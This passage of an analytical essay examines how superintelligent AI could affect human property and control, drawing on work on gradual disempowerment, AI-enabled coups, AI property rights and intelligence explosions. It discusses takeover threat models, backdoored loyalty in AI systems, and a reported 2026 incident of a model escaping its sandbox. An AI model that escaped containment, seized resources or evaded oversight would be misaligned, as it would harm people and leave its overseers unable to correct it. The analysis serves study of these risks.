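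Economists distinguish capital, which people own, from labour, which people do. An AI might be manufactured and sold like a tractor but learn and make decisions like a farmhand, whom nobody owns. Kulveit noted that slavery had already blurred this distinction.

The forecast that today's owners will stay rich depends much more on whether an AI can keep its earnings, and whether anyone enforces the owners' claims, than on whether those earnings are called wages or profits. The label does not change how much money anyone has. If the claims fail, equal returns and careful saving will not keep the owners rich.

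Kulveit also used a calculation to show how unreliable a forecast becomes when it relies on many assumptions. If ten separate issues could each overturn the result, and the usual assumption about each is 60 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten assumptions are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

The multiplication is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and these probably are not. If courts still enforce human property, it is also more likely that humans own most capital and that governments can collect taxes. If the first assumption is 60 per cent likely and each of the others is 95 per cent likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 38 per cent. If some assumptions conflict, as Kulveit suspected they do in some economic models, the chance could be lower than 0.6 per cent. Two wrong assumptions might also cancel out and leave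 the conclusion true. The 0.6 per cent figure therefore illustrates why a long list of assumptions should worry us, but does not estimate how likely human property is to survive. A detailed forecast of how property would end is open to the same objection.

### The landowners who lost their lead

The AI blogger Beren argued that humans could lose their dominant position even if everyone respected property and nobody used force. He cited Europe's landed aristocracy as a precedent. Before the industrial revolution, landowners held most of the capital and had great influence over governments. They seemed ideally placed to profit from the enormous investments that canals, railways and factories needed, yet within a century or two they had become minor players or irrelevant.

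Beren thought landowners lost their position because the form of capital changed. Most growth came from new businesses that they did not understand and could not easily buy into. Many factory owners started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. A landlord who knew how much wheat a field could produce had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field might earn, so he could not set the rent high enough to capture all the gains. Beren expected the same difficulty with the new forms of capital that AI will create. An index fund, which buys small stakes in many companies, wouldn't solve this, because it misses most new private firms.

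If newcomers gain even a little of the new wealth, the original owners' share keeps falling. Suppose newcomers get 1 per cent of the wealth added each time the economy doubles. The original owners' share then falls by half a per cent per doubling and halves after about 138 doublings. That would take over eleven years in an economy that doubled every month, or thousands of years in one that grew at today's pace. But Beren guessed that existing owners captured less than half of the new value in the industrial revolution. If newcomers get half of the wealth added at each doubling, the original owners' share halves in fewer than three doublings. Their wealth still grows by 50 per cent each time, so they could become very rich while owning less and less of the economy.

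The history only partly fits this argument. Some British landowners did very well out of industry. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family is still rich from land that became part of central London. Cheap imported grain and heavy inheritance taxes ruined many estates, and neither involved a failure to invest in factories.

The larger problem with the comparison is that nobody owned the industrialists. A mill owner kept the fortune he made, but when an AI runs a company today, the profits go to the company's human shareholders. Trammell and Patel expected entrepreneurs themselves to become capital that families owned and passed down. Beren's argument therefore requires AIs to acquire wealth of their own, by law or in practice. He thought humans could keep their position by preventing the emergence of AIs that could copy themselves, trade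 and support themselves independently.

Even owners who kept every share might lose control of their companies. Beren pointed out that managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that an investor with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. If the managers were also cleverer and thought much faster, shareholders could still receive dividends and vote at annual meetings but have no real say in how the company was run.

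### Whether machines would have reason to respect human property

Human owners may eventually be unable to defend their property against machines. Some recent writers argue that the machines might choose to respect it anyway.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson examines what a superintelligence would do if it cared nothing for people and only wanted resources. The paper begins with an easy case in which the machine wants zinc and can either buy or steal it. Suppose the machine gains 5 from buying, gains 10 from a theft that goes unpunished, and loses 5 if people punish the theft. If people lose 8 from a theft and 3 from punishing it, they will punish it. The machine can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If people would lose 12 from punishing the theft, they won't punish it, so the machine steals.

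Thompson then removed people's protections one by one. If the machine is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival machine, it takes less from them so that they stay. If they are trapped, a patient machine still takes only part of what they produce, like a dictator who wants to collect taxes again next year. If it has no long-term interest in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concluded that the worst outcome requires a machine that people cannot punish or escape and that considers only the short term.

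How patient a machine should be depends on what it can earn elsewhere. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year. A machine that takes everything gets 100 once, because people then stop producing. A machine that takes 40 every year, starting now, gets income with a present value of 440 if the interest rate is 10 per cent. At an interest rate of 100 per cent, which Trammell and Patel used as an example for an automated economy, that income is worth only 80, and the machine does better by taking everything and investing it. Human output might grow just as quickly, which would restore the incentive to let people keep producing. But if people produce only a tiny part of total output, the land under their houses could be worth more to the machine than anything they make there.

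The patient dictator also protects people less than property rights do. Serfs whose lord takes 40 per cent of the harvest every year can survive, but they do not own their farms the way a modern homeowner owns a house.

Another approach is to let AIs own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace. If AIs could own things, make contracts and sue people who harmed them, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would have a reason not to jeopardize future ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly proposes that AIs should own the computers they run on and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that a violent takeover would be inefficient for a machine whose existence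 was secure. That security would remove self-preservation as a motive for violence, but a machine that wanted more resources would still have a motive.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argued in *The case for AI property rights* that if a group of AIs robbed humans, everyone's confidence in property would weaken and each member of the group would have to worry about being the next victim. He compared this to Alaska, which contains about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal hands that the other 49 states could take by changing the law, but don't. He also discussed his proposal in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

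AIs might end up owning almost everything without stealing anything. When a reader raised this in a discussion of Salib and Goldstein's article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the reply was that it depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. Mowshowitz argued that AIs will find it hard to do business if they cannot own property, but that if they can, the best investors will be AIs, and they will gradually accumulate the capital even if they respect all human property rights.

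He also expected that AIs might eventually take human property while continuing to respect one another's. There are precedents for this. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokee off their land in Georgia, and the state gave the land to white settlers by lottery. Settlers and investors went on trusting American property law because they did not expect their own property to be taken in the same way.

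The Alaska comparison is weaker for the same reason. Alaskans can vote in federal elections, and people in Ohio can imagine the other states turning on them next. An AI would know that it could never become a human, so a rule that stripped only humans of their property might not frighten it. Assadi's argument would be stronger in a society where it was hard to separate humans from AIs as owners, for example if people and machines jointly owned many companies, or if some of the richest owners were copies of human minds.

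## Who controls outcomes after the transition

Human property would be safe after a transition only if somebody powerful enough wanted to protect it. Who that would be is a question about control, which is separate from understanding. People control an outcome to the extent that it would have been different if they had wanted something different. A neurologist with motor neurone disease may understand her illness better than anyone and still be unable to stop it. The owner of a jet engine firm may be unable to follow his engineers' calculations, but if he tells them to build a quieter engine, they will.

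The owner still has to know what he wants and be able to tell whether he got it, for instance by measuring the noise. If his engineers also chose the microphones and wrote all the reports, he could go on giving orders without knowing whether anyone followed them. People could therefore control a society whose workings they did not understand, but only if they had reliable information about its results.

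People might end up in the owner's position after a transition that met the incomprehensibility criterion, or in the neurologist's after one that did not. It also matters which people are in control, if any.

| Who controls | Whose change of mind would change the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Humans broadly | That of most adults, who vote, buy things and can refuse to work | A referendum that the government obeys |
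| A few humans | That of a ruler or a company's leaders | A dictatorship |
| AI systems | That of the machines | The Culture's Minds, when they ignore their passengers |
| Nobody | No one's, because rivals would displace anyone who acted differently | An arms race that every side would like to end |

In the last and least familiar case, competition leaves nobody in charge. Suppose half of an industry keeps people checking what its machines do and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other half drops the checks and grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the firms that kept the checks have about 9 per cent of the business. Every owner might have preferred an industry in which people checked everything, but none could bring that about alone. A law that bound all the firms could restore control, so this outcome arises only where nobody can bind all the competitors.

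These cases can occur together. A town could vote on its schools while a company's board decided what the machines were for and competition between countries determined the pace of change.

### Machines that leave some things alone

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Michael Nielsen questioned the assumption that superintelligent machines would take over everything. He distinguished a Dominant AI, which seizes control of all the areas where people consider their own dominance important, from a Limited AI, which leaves some of those areas alone. Nielsen thought that very intelligent beings might be neither inclined nor able to run other people's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

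He also compared people with bacteria. Each has a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance. Superintelligent machines might similarly want to dominate a niche that people hardly occupy, and would then have little reason to compete with people for resources. Parts of human life would go on much as before, under human control and as predictable or unpredictable as ever. People might even use the machines, as they have used the penicillin mould. Institutions such as marriage and town councils could survive more or less unchanged, even though this would be a singularity by Good's definition.

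Feynman was only one person, though. If there were a thousand superintelligent machines, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of wanting to run human affairs, at least one almost certainly would. The others might stop it, but people would then depend on those machines for protection. The argument about niches also depends on what the machines need. Machines that ran on sunlight near Mercury might rarely compete with people, whereas data centres on Earth use land and electricity that people also want.

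Nielsen's definition depends on what people consider important. If voters lost interest in economic policy and left it to machines, the machines that set interest rates and taxes could count as limited, even though they would have as much power as if they had seized it.

### Values chosen at the start

Nielsen mostly considered what machines might want, but Bostrom, in the same 1998 discussion, expected the machines' makers to decide that. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have good enough technology to make the world match its values, and that its builders should be able to influence those values. One could therefore predict a good deal about the future by working out who would build the first superintelligence and what they would want.

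Bostrom's track hypothesis holds that the most influential people when superintelligence arrives are likely to hold only a fairly small number of different values. Each value corresponds to an end state containing as much as possible of whatever it favours, such as pleasure. Once events were on a track towards one of these end states, they would continue until they reached it.

He did not expect a superintelligence to rebel against its values and look for worthier ones. He thought one could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning as much matter as possible into park benches, and his only reservation was that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

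On this account, only the makers have a great deal of control, and they can exercise it only once. Later generations would live with the course the makers had chosen. Courts and parliaments would survive if the makers valued them or if these institutions served something else the makers valued.

The hypothesis holds only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a machine would have unintended values only if its makers had made a serious mistake. He later devoted much of *Superintelligence* to how easily people could make that mistake. The hypothesis is also most plausible if there is a single superintelligence, or several that want the same thing. If their values differed, they would have to bargain or fight, and the result might suit none of their makers. Bostrom thought economic theory would make such competitors partly predictable,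 but we could know that they will bargain sensibly without knowing what they will agree on.

Even knowing the track may not let us predict much detail, since it could be hard to calculate, for example, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure. The makers might also want people to go on deciding things for themselves. If they built a machine whose only aim was to carry out the results of free elections, everyone would know its values, but predicting the future would still require predicting the elections. The track hypothesis is therefore more informative about futures in which a few people have settled everything in advance than about those in which people broadly stay in control.

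### Seizure of power by a small group

A superintelligence that did exactly what it was told could be dangerous if the people controlling it had bad aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a risk separate from takeover by AI. It argues against the common view that everything will be fine as long as AI systems do what their designers intend.

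Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. People who seize power now need soldiers who will obey them and officials who will keep working. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to that one person. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that other people use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

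Speed could also reduce the number of people who take part in decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last hundred years of events squeezed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. People could not speed up as much as technology, so it would be rather like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help a president decide in 20 minutes, but they would be less help to a legislature whose members had to travel to the capital, hear from their voters and debate.

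The paper recommends preparing now by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It says that agreements to share power are feasible only before the intelligence explosion, presumably because the strongest party would have little reason to share afterwards. However, spreading powerful AI among several groups makes a single ruler less likely but competition more likely, and competition can leave nobody in control of decisions.

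### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that small improvements in AI could cause this, even without a sudden jump in ability or a machine plotting against its owners. Disempowerment here means that humans lose the ability to affect how their society develops.

Economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and follow the rules. Kulveit and colleagues thought the second reason might be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society that didn't need them.

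In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customers have earned wages too. If wages dwindled and nothing replaced them, firms would have less reason to make what households want. Machines would also take over more of the decisions about whom to hire and what to build. Firms could replace workers without wishing anybody harm, because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes mostly don't apply to machines. Young people might stop training for work they expected machines to take, which would make employers more dependent on machines.

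States also depend on people. Governments that needed taxpayers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Governments of "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, have less need to respond to what their citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues expected taxes on AI profits to have the same effect as oil revenue. Machines could also replace the guards and watch for unrest, which would make revolution, the last resort of people with no other influence, much harder.

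Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April 2025, on the same comparison. They argued that once governments and companies get their income from AI, they will lose their incentive to invest in people, as some governments did when they struck oil. They wanted to spread AI widely enough that ordinary people would stay economically useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions before that income arrived.

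Culture is a less obvious case. An ideology or a fashion can harm the people who adopt it, but until now it has needed people to pass it on, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can make even another company's model behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but Sydney is an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

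Trouble in one of these systems can make the others worse. Suppose there are no jobs, so a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves an economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and they have less to bargain with if it starts ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues described this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

In the milder outcome, people would be comfortable but have little influence. Elections would continue and politicians would still pass laws, but these institutions would no longer serve their function, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones meant. Human art might flourish but hardly matter, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America are producing remarkable work while remaining marginal in the countries around them.

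In the worse outcome, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities, and humanity might die out. This could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked. People might understand very little of what was happening, or they might follow every step of the decline and still be unable to stop it.

### Whether people would let it happen

One objection is that people would notice and do something. Kulveit and colleagues replied that the companies that gained from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would help them grow further. Another objection is that the systems would keep one another in check, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues answered that the same connections can do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades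 using their money to influence both the law and public opinion about smoking.

These replies show only that resistance could fail. Tobacco is an awkward example because many governments did eventually restrict advertising and ban smoking indoors. But these measures took a long time, and the companies needed human customers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected more broadly that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that might slow or reverse the decline. These scenarios treat people as onlookers, but English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who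 may be better placed to organise.

Beliefs can also have large effects before the technology does. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect machines to make them powerless might revolt, or elect a government that bans the machines, years before any machine could do their jobs. Jedlička called such a sudden break a "social singularity". He also doubted that decline would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

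Jedlička is right that the forecast mostly leaves out conflict, and a decline without serious opposition is hard to reconcile with the history of the last two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but mainly to say that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. The machine-breakers did resist, but Jedlička himself notes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed their scripts. People would therefore have to turn their protests into lasting rules while employers and governments still needed their cooperation.

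Differences between countries might not last either. A country that kept people in charge of its army and economy would have to keep up with rivals that did not. Jedlička suggested that the European Union's welfare systems could absorb job losses better than America's. That would prevent a lot of hardship, but citizens would also come to depend on the state.

The claim that states serve people because they need them may be too strong. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and would make poor soldiers, yet governments spend heavily on them. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners have working children who also vote, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Neither example shows what a state would do if it needed nobody. But Norway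 suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a lot.

Machines that took over the guards' work could perhaps also take over their role as a check on rulers. Engineers might build security robots that refused unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Whoever wrote the robots' instructions would then have some of the power that soldiers have now, and a small group might write those instructions in its own favour.

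Kulveit and colleagues admitted that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggested ways to measure it, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Such figures would at least make it easier to tell whether people were losing control while they could still act.

### Who was deciding in 2026

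People still make the important decisions about advanced AI, and a small number of company leaders make many of them. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October, and the company announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

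OpenAI chose when to pause its training and when to resume it. The pauses are evidence of how a company behaves when it can still interrupt its own training, but not of whether anyone could pause a superintelligence.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express describes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian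 ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take it too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he said research itself was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Competition limited what even companies willing to slow down would offer. The Indian Express reported Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

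At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

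In November Amodei followed his essay with proposed principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thought the risk of disaster from AI depended heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

On 3 December officials met representatives of the companies and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. Under the accord as signed, a company that missed these deadlines would face no legal penalty.

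## What the choice of definition changes

Two people could agree about who will own the machines, whether anyone will earn a wage and how much of the result people will understand, and still disagree about whether to call it a singularity. Although they would disagree only about a word, the definition people choose affects which questions they ask, what evidence they look for and sometimes what they do with their money.

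### Questions that people stopped asking

In 1998 Robin Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept a great many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. He also noted that Vinge did not treat the future as unknowable, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what would come after the singularity.

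Hanson took the comparison with God's will from Anders Sandberg, who had separated three ideas of the singularity: people turning into something completely different and unknowable, progress reaching its fastest point and starting to slow, and a date beyond which nobody can predict or understand much. Sandberg thought the first was the most dangerous, because people easily come to see such an overwhelming change as destiny. They then stop asking questions about it and feel helpless.

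The science fiction writer David Brin thought a singularity was very likely, but he placed the idea in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence. His examples included the enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised nuclear energy "too cheap to meter". In 2025 Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within reach. The similarity does not make Altman wrong, but nuclear power stations work and still have not made electricity too cheap to meter.

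Advocates of the singularity have resented the comparison with religion. Yudkowsky sorted the serious meanings of the word into three schools, then added a fourth, "Apocalyptism", for the view of someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article and concludes that some crazy nerds expect a huge, unspecified event. He objected that this version leaves out every claim one could argue about. But advocates had partly invited the comparison. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky had used "Techno-Rapture" as a name for the final stage and declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen Buddhist reply that rejects the question.

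The comparison with religion is most damaging when the singularity is defined in a way that leaves nothing to check. A forecast can sound like prophecy and still be well founded. If astronomers announced that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2040, for example, other astronomers could check the orbit.

In its defence, the incomprehensibility criterion discourages people from assuming that present habits will continue. Altman remarked that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. He hoped that jobs a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us and feel important to the people doing them. He allowed for jobs we would hardly recognise but didn't ask whether jobs would still exist.

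Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, liked the idea of a singularity because it jolts people out of expecting linear change. But he worried that the mathematical word also encourages people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden jump. He suggested replacing it with "the transcendence", though that sounds about as religious.

People can heed the warning without giving up on the subject. The Australian writer Damien Broderick urged readers not to postpone thinking about the singularity, in case they lost the chance to keep their "hands on the reins". He then noted that he was still describing the future with a metaphor about horses. In the same discussion, Mitchell Porter suggested a more systematic method, which is to list the assumptions on which scenarios disagree, turn each into a question, and draw up a grid with a cell for every combination of answers. An empty cell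 is a kind of future that nobody has worked out. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cells, and "Will people still work for wages?" would be only one of the ten. Using such a grid seems a better protection against present habits of thought than declaring all these futures unknowable.

### How anyone could tell that it had happened

If a singularity must be incomprehensible, nobody could ever fully confirm a prediction that one would happen by 2040. A judge in 2040 would have to establish that no explanation of the new society could ever work on an unaugmented human. Failing to find such an explanation would not be enough, because somebody might find one later. People could still disprove the prediction by explaining the new society to one another.

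People might also fail to notice that they no longer understand the economy. Suppose food prices rise because machines are bargaining over something people have no concept of, but everyone blames the weather. Most people would still tell a pollster that they understood the economy.

Forecasting the event is no easier. Researchers can extend a trend in chip speeds, but they have no measurements over time of how incomprehensible society is.

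One could turn the criterion into a test. A hundred adults would get a year of the best available teaching, then answer fifty questions about what the economy will do next. If they did no better than chance, the society would count as incomprehensible. This might work fairly well, but the test's designer would have chosen the length of the teaching, the questions and the pass mark. The test would also measure prediction more than understanding.

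Other terms avoid the difficulty by leaving human understanding out. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research that is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a change at least as great as "the agricultural or industrial revolution". This left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

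- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of all wages, without help and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

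Karnofsky wanted his definition to help people imagine how they would judge whether transformative AI had arrived. He also used it to forecast at least a 10 per cent chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years. The test about jobs is the easiest to apply, because someone could list the jobs of 2016 and test whether machines could do them. The other two tests depend on what people eventually decide caused a transition, and economists still disagree about how many breaks the industrial era contained.

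He meant the term to be broader than superintelligence or AGI. A system that could only generate and test scientific hypotheses might qualify if it sped up science enough. The definition also leaves open what happens to institutions, since contracts, marriage and the state all survived the industrial revolution. But readers may easily underestimate the change that "transformative" implies. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the term refers to an extremely large change, and distinguishes it from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

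Good's term "intelligence explosion" has also come back into use. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a different test for an explosion driven by software. AI's contribution to its own improvement must be strong enough to accelerate progress even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. AI companies keep adding both, so applying the test requires an estimate of how progress would have gone without those additions. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research.

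Much of the argument among modellers is about r, the returns to research effort. Once machines do all the research, better AI has the same effect as adding researchers, but the easy discoveries run out. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If r is above 1, each doubling of AI's efficiency takes less time than the one before. For instance, if every doubling took 80 per cent as long as the previous one, progress would be about nine times as fast after ten doublings.

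Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years, so a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. But there might well be other obstacles. The limited data suggest that such an explosion could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and nobody knows yet whether they do.

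An intelligence explosion could also be hard to recognise, because companies hold most of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Parliament could pass a law to obtain those figures, but if a singularity is defined as something nobody will ever understand, no law could make it measurable.

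Several researchers and funders have adopted the newer vocabulary. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that it was renaming its programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites a series of papers with "intelligence explosion" in their titles. But "singularity" is still used. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report from July 2026 on constraints that "could delay a technological singularity". These are limits on dividing research among many machines working at once, so even there the focus is mainly on causes. A few titles cannot establish how common each term is.

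### The claims of 2025 and 2026

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. Nothing that crosses it can come back, and nobody outside can see what happens inside. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, he could have meant either that people could no longer turn back or that they could no longer predict what comes next.

If he meant that people could not see ahead, he contradicts himself in the rest of his essay, where he predicts that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. The first prediction looks fairly accurate, judging by OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts.

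The claim was also premature by Good's definition, because Altman described humanity as only close to building superintelligence. He did say that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, but he based this on the hundreds of millions of people who relied on it, a standard Google's search engine would have met years earlier.

Altman's statement is most plausible if a singularity is a process of self-improvement that can start weakly. He described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human help. The statement is harder to judge if it means that nobody could turn back. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a company could still stop training for a few days, though that is much less than turning back. But Altman also endorsed slowing down, which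 would have little point if the outcome no longer depended on what anyone did.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomously, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had treated full recursive self-improvement, in which systems can fully build their own successors, as still to come. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a process that still includes people. Such a partly automated process is a borderline case even for definitions based on causes.

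Amodei was not announcing a singularity under the incomprehensibility criterion. He said at the start of the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", so he apparently expects a future that he can describe and that still has elections.

Olson (2026) covered Chan and colleagues' paper for Axios on 28 September, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They claimed only that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They thought the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

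As evidence, the paper cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic produced that figure itself. Other evidence in the paper is less impressive; GPT-6, for example, still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

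The paper also allows that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In that case there would be a singularity by Good's definition, but perhaps not by one based on effects on society.

Later evidence suggests that AI research has sped up, though by much less than tenfold. In November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported on a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as before, and that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the doubled pace only fits two years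 of advances into one, which is far slower than fitting years of advances into months.

None of these statements is a claim that people can no longer understand what is going on. Chan and colleagues come closest when they remark that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee.

### Saving and making laws beforehand

Suppose a 40-year-old woman expects superhuman machines by 2035 and is deciding whether to pay into a pension. She reasons that the arrival of such machines would be a singularity, that no property survives a singularity, and that saving is therefore pointless. She defines a singularity by its cause in the first step and by its effects in the second, so she has assumed that superhuman machines would end property without giving any reason to believe it.

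She has to judge how likely courts and pension funds are to honour her claim once the machines have arrived, and how much she would need the money. Neither judgement depends on whether she calls the event a singularity or a surge. If she puts the chance of payment at 70 per cent, and the pension would otherwise be worth $30,000, its expected value is $21,000. If wages had collapsed, a pension that survived could be all she had to live on, whereas a generous universal income might make it almost unnecessary.

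Someone who believed that nothing could be known about the period after 2035 could not do this calculation. But they would have no more reason to spend the money than to save it, for much the same reason that Bostrom thought they would have no reason to try to influence the future.

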